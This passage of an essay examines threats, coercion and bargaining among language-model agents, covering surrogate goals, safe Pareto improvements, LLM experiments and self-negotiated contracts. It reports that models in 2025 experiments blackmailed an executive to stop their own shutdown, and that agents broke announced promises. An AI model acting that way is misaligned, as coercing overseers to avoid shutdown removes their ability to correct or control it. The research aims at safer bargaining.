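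The way researchers describe a game also affects how models play it. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* compared games told as stories, such as one about a climate summit, with versions that stated the payoffs in numbers. With numbers, models found the Nash equilibrium 6.2 percentage points more often and reached the best outcome for the group 4.1 points less often. Experiments that state every payoff may therefore make agents look more selfish than they would be in an ordinary task. Adding penalty contracts, mediators or side payments improved group outcomes in the same tests. To learn whether agents respond more strongly to penalties than to rewards, researchers would have to test the same agents with penalties and rewards of equal size.

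### Threats outside the games

Language models also threatened people in experiments that Anthropic and other researchers ran in 2025. Leading models had to either abandon the mission in their prompts or misbehave, and *Good Models, Bad Choices* recounts that some of them blackmailed executives at an invented company. These threats were compellent when they aimed to make an executive cancel a planned shutdown. The models had private information to use against him, as in Mechanical Blackmail, but no program to publish it automatically. If he had refused, the model would still have had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

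Coercion between agents of equal standing has had mixed results. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that negotiations ending without a deal largely cancelled out agents' gains from coercion. Schelling's theory leads us to expect such losses when coercion fails, and both sides bear them.

A target that refuses threats but accepts offers must also be able to tell them apart. It cannot rely on the wording alone, as the mill's demand for a higher price from the bakery showed. *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers*, by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, examines how agents reason about threats and offers, not how well they use them. Smith and colleagues list the paper as forthcoming.

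More capable agents may be better at using threats without being easier to threaten. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gains from an agreement but took more from weaker counterparts. If the same holds for threats, replacing a model with a newer one could lead to fewer failed negotiations but worse terms for whoever has the older model.

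### What does an agent have to lose?

In the games between agents, the punishment was a number or a sentence in a prompt, so GPT-5.2 itself lost nothing when its imaginary country suffered losses. The games show that agents can make conditional threats, keep track of an opponent's record and announce one action while planning another, but not how often they would do these things when a mistake would lose somebody money or kill them. Real stakes could make agents more cautious, but would also give them more to protect.

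When an agent handles real money, its owner bears any loss, so its response to a threat may depend on what the owner has told it to protect. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a test of surrogate goals, used a prompt that told agents to give in to highly effective threats and ignore empty ones. A compliance rate measured under those instructions reflects the prompt as well as the model, and might be reversed if an owner gave the opposite instructions.

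None of these experiments measures q, the share of agents that would pay, which an extortionist would want to know. Suppose researchers gave shops' agents small real budgets and had another agent demand $10 from each, threatening a flood of false orders that would cost $100. If the chance of a flood is 60% after refusal and 10% after payment, paying saves an expected $50, so an agent that weighs costs should pay. If the chance after payment is 55%, paying saves only $5, and the agent should refuse. An agent that paid in both cases would be responding to the threat but ignoring the assurance, and an extortionist could exploit it without keeping its word.

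## Can agents limit the damage of threats or rely on promises?

A policy of refusing threats fails when the threatener misjudges the target or commits itself first, and the target then suffers the full punishment. Another approach is to try to make threats harmless even when threateners carry them out. The agent's owner gives it a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, in the hope that threateners will threaten this goal instead of anything valuable.

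Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). His example is Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. She changes her own values so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive. The idea came from unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems.

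The owner of an AI agent has some control over what the agent responds to, whereas people can't easily choose to dread a sphere. Suppose an extortionist demands $10 from a shop and threatens a flood of false orders, which would cost the shop $100 and the extortionist $20. The shop's agent pays 80% of the time, and the extortionist punishes every refusal. The owner now tells the agent to treat a threat to burn $19 exactly like the threat of a flood, and makes sure extortionists know this.

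| | Threat to send a flood | Threat to burn $19 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's loss if its agent pays | $10 | $10 |
| Shop's loss if its agent refuses | $100 | $0 |
| Shop's average loss | $28 | $8 |
| Extortionist's cost if the agent refuses | $20 | $19 |
| Extortionist's average gain | $4.00 | $4.20 |

The extortionist switches to the second threat because it gains 20 cents by doing so, and the shop saves $20 on average. The shop still loses $8 to extortion because a surrogate goal removes only the harm done by threats that fail.

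Baumann also considers surrogate goals whose violation would do good. The owner could tell the agent to treat a $19 donation to a hospital as a harm, so that carrying out a threat would help patients. He considers this version brittle, partly because the agent must not start preventing ordinary donations.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used. They are "safe" because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone. In the example, both sides do better with the surrogate threat whether the shop's agent pays 30%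 of the time or 95%.

Ordinary compromises lack this property. Two drivers playing Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who already expects the other to swerve would do worse by agreeing to the toss, and both drivers may expect the other to swerve. Even a driver who expects to swerve has a reason to claim otherwise.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how to avoid the argument. In its version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Without an agreement, the second player would never concede, because swerving always gives it more. But the total of 8 is larger than in any other outcome, so the players can base an agreement on it. They each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal the papers together, and the agreement binds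 them to do what it prescribes for that combination.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", for instance, the second concedes, and the first receives 8 but hands over 3 of it. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same incentives to dare or swerve as before. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each dares one time in six in both games, but the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

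The players have agreed to make a clash less harmful without agreeing who should give way. This is also the method's main limit, because a party that would have conceded a lot still does, and an extortionist collects as much as before.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center's 2026 research plan, describes another kind of safe Pareto improvement, called renegotiation. Each agent makes its usual demand, and only if the demands clash do the agents look for something better than a fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which neither agent need end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the earlier example, where two agents must divide 100 hours of computer time, A insists on 67 hours and B on 50. A would get 50 hours by accepting B's demand, and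 B would get 33 by accepting A's, so they can fall back on 50 and 33. Leaving the other 17 hours unused ensures that neither agent gets more from a clash than it would have got by giving in, so the fallback does not reward stubbornness.

The conditions are demanding. The agents must commit independently, each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and they must not expect agents that reject renegotiation to bargain harder against those that accept it. DiGiovanni's agenda lists all three as assumptions to relax or examine further.

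### Why would a threatener change its target?

The shop's owner chose $19 because a flood costs the extortionist $20. But Tobias Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that threateners may know more about their own costs than targets do. An extortionist that has hijacked other people's computers might be able to send a flood for $12. It would rather do this than burn $19, so it would keep threatening the shop with a flood.

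The owner could reduce the sum to $11, which would attract both kinds of extortionist but also make extortion cheaper. For an extortionist that pays $20 for a flood and threatens 10,000 shops, the share of shops that must pay for the threats to be profitable would fall from about 67% to 53%. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) describes this drawback as a worse bargaining position for the target. The surrogate threat also has to match the original in ways other than price. Baumann notes that death threats are illegal, whereas threatening to make a platinum sphere presumably is not, so Alice's surrogate goal might attract people who would never have threatened her life.

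An owner could instead make the agent more stubborn about threats to the real goal. That would push extortionists who knew about the surrogate towards threatening it. But an extortionist who had never heard of the surrogate would still threaten a flood, and would send it when the agent refused to give in.

An extortionist might also threaten both the original goal and the surrogate goal to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that an extortionist who wants a bigger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere or burn more money.

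A surrogate goal also deflects threats only if extortionists believe the agent has it. We usually infer what agents value from what they do. A shop's agent that spends all day processing orders seems to care about orders, but if it ignores burning money except when someone threatens to burn some, observers have little evidence that it cares about that too. It could provide evidence by paying to prevent fires, but this would waste the owner's money. Baumann hopes that developers will be able to make an AI system's goals visible to everyone. If they can't, the extortionist threatens a flood as before, and the shop is no worse off than it would have been without the surrogate goal.

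### Will people bargain harder if conflict is cheaper?

Once the shop loses nothing by refusing, its owner has a reason to make the agent refuse more often. Suppose the agent now rejects half of all threats to burn money but still pays 80% of the time when threatened with a flood. The extortionist would then lose $4.50 on average by threatening to burn $19, so it would go back to threatening floods. The surrogate goal works only if the owner doesn't make the agent refuse more often and the extortionist knows this.

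DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways of ruling out such opportunism. "Participation independence" requires an agent to demand as much as it would if the other side had not joined the arrangement. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to demand as much as it would if it had known from the start that the other side would not join. An agent that demands 60% of a resource from everyone, whether or not they have joined, meets the first standard. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would stay out. Such an agent demands more because it hopes the arrangement will limit the damage of a conflict, and a partner that stays out faces the higher demand with no protection against a real fight. The agenda leaves open which standard is necessary.

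The order of decisions may matter too. An agent that acquires the surrogate goal before deciding how hard to bargain has something to lose from the threats it provokes. But if its owner sets the demands before adding the surrogate goal, the owner has no stake in those threats.

The agent must also keep the surrogate goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent that really dreads platinum spheres would want to protect itself from threats to make them, by deleting the goal or adding a second surrogate to shield the first. Baumann answers that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he admits it is unclear how to build this in. DiGiovanni's agenda describes a less drastic design, in which the agent only has to concede to surrogate threats as often as it would to equally credible threats against the real goal, and need not dread anything new.

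### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Maxime Riché and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading them would have cost. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

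The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model that had received extra training in rewriting threats.
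- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught a model to answer both kinds of threat alike.

They sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured the gap between how often a model conceded to the surrogate threat and how often the unmodified model conceded to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the smallest gap, the three-step procedure a slightly larger one, and the prompt a much larger one.

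In the three-step procedure, the model that decides whether to concede never sees the words "surrogate goal" or learns that the real threat is to burn money. This is an advantage because, if the model had the full explanation, the fact that refusal would hurt nobody might influence its answer.

A surrogate goal should not affect the agent's other behaviour, so the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the prompt changed them by slightly over 5% if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% if it did not. The prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus's scores fell most, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's stayed about the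 same. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores.

The results show that an owner can make a model respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one, at least when the only choices are to give in or refuse. A real restaurant owner could also advertise to counter the rumours, and it's not clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The models are also old, as the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. That model refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 scenarios.

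More importantly, no threatener took part, so the experiment tested whether the target keeps its side of the arrangement, not whether an extortionist would believe the target and switch. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would test both.

DiGiovanni's agenda focuses more on the risk that someone will rule out these arrangements by accident. An AI system might hastily bind itself to a demand that leaves no room for renegotiation. A developer might, as a precaution, forbid its system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to give that approval. The Center plans to test whether models recommend such commitments. It has found, anecdotally, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a good deal of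 background.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Surrogate goals make failed threats less harmful, but an agent that could rely on promises might not need to make threats. In the earlier experiments on announcements, models often did not do what they had announced when nothing bound them to it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tests what happens when agents can write binding agreements.

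Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board of coloured squares and try to reach the opposite corner. An agent gives up a red chip to enter a red square and a blue chip to enter a blue one. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corners. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, both agents can finish alone. On another 20, each needs the other's chips, and on the remaining 40, only one of them needs help.

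In the main version of the game, agents cannot swap chips directly. Instead, one agent promises to pay for some of the other's later moves in return for the same favour, and either can later fail to pay. Each of six models played against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the models failed to honour 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have happened because the agent lacked the chips to pay.

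The researchers then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before play began. A tile contract listed the squares that each agent would pay for, and software carried out the payments. An agent that had run out of the necessary chips scored zero. A natural-language contract covered the same sort of promise, but it consisted only of the agents' conversation, and another model judged whether it covered each move. In a points contract, an agent promised the other a share of the 20 points it would earn for finishing.

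| | Points earned, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both agents finished |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% |
| Tile contract | 89% | 79% |
| Natural-language contract | 75% | 57% |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% |

Only the tile contract made much difference. In a separate version of the game, agents could swap chips on the spot, so neither had to trust the other to hand over chips later. In that version, the tile contract raised the points earned only from 81% to 84% of the maximum. This suggests that the contract helped mainly by making promises of later delivery reliable, as the theory of commitment predicts.

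Natural-language contracts failed because they left gaps that the agents often did not fill. On boards where each agent needed the other, the contracts typically covered slightly more than one of the two squares that each agent needed help with. The agents had to arrange the rest during play, and they made half as many such arrangements with a natural-language contract as with a tile contract. When they turned down an offer, they usually gave the existing contract as the reason. The judge contributed little to the failure, since it was wrong about only three of the 1,155 moves it approved.

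Contracts also reflected bargaining power. On boards where only one agent needed help, tile contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger agent's. Points contracts were often lopsided, and 39% of those on these boards promised something to only one agent. Stronger agents that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer secured a net 7.4 points on average. As the stronger player, GPT-4.1 negotiated a net 12.9 points when it could see how badly its partner needed help and 5.1 when it could not.

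These ultimatums may be warnings rather than threats. An agent that can finish alone, and would do so anyway, is giving a warning when it says it will walk away. If the other agent has offered enough points to make helping worthwhile, walking away would leave the stronger agent worse off, and the ultimatum becomes a threat. The agents could harm each other only by withholding help, so the experiment does not test whether contracts would lead them to give up a more harmful threat.

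### When is paying better than threatening?

Suppose agent A wants agent B to do a job worth $18 to A that would cost B $10. If B thinks there is only a 50% chance that A will pay, A must promise more than $20, which is more than the job is worth to A. A could instead make a threat that would cost A $6 to carry out. If B complies with probability q, the threat's expected value to A is 18q − 6(1 − q), so it is worth making if q is above 25%.

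With an enforceable contract, A can offer B $11, which B will accept, and be certain of gaining $7. Threatening is then better for A only if q, the chance that B gives in, is above about 54%. Contracts make a threatener more selective, but it still has reason to threaten a target that nearly always gives in. If B gives in 90% of the time, the threat is worth an average of $15.60 to A, more than twice as much as the contract. B can change this by becoming harder to threaten, and a policy of refusal is easier to maintain when the other side has a good alternative to fighting.

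### How an extortionist could use contracts

An extortionist can use the same tools. It could lodge a $25 deposit with a program that pays the money to a stranger if a shop refuses its demand and no flood follows. Sending the flood costs only $20, so it would rather do that than lose the deposit, which makes the threat credible. It could lodge another deposit to guarantee that it will leave a shop alone once the shop pays, an assurance extortionists usually can't give. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* similarly argues that letting agents read each other's code might make aggressive commitments, as well as cooperative ones, more credible and so more attractive.

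Enforceable contracts would also let extortionists demand money that the target does not yet have, without taking a hostage as Schelling's robber did. If a shop has only $10 in its account but would pay $90 to avoid a flood, an extortionist could make it sign a contract to pay $9 a month for ten months.

Whoever runs the system that enforces contracts could refuse to enforce those in which one side offers only to refrain from harm, just as courts do not help blackmailers. But this rule would also block the settlement of an honest lawsuit. It would also be easy to evade. The fraudulent company in the surrogate-goal experiment was selling a directory listing, so its contract with the restaurant would have looked like any other sale.

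Targets can also use contracts. The ten factory owners could sign one that split the loss from a single closure equally, so that defying the inspector would cost each of them 10 instead of the 60 they each spend obeying her. They need to sign it and show it to her before she commits to closing a factory. If they do, and she would rather not close one when that won't make them obey, they may not have to pay anything.
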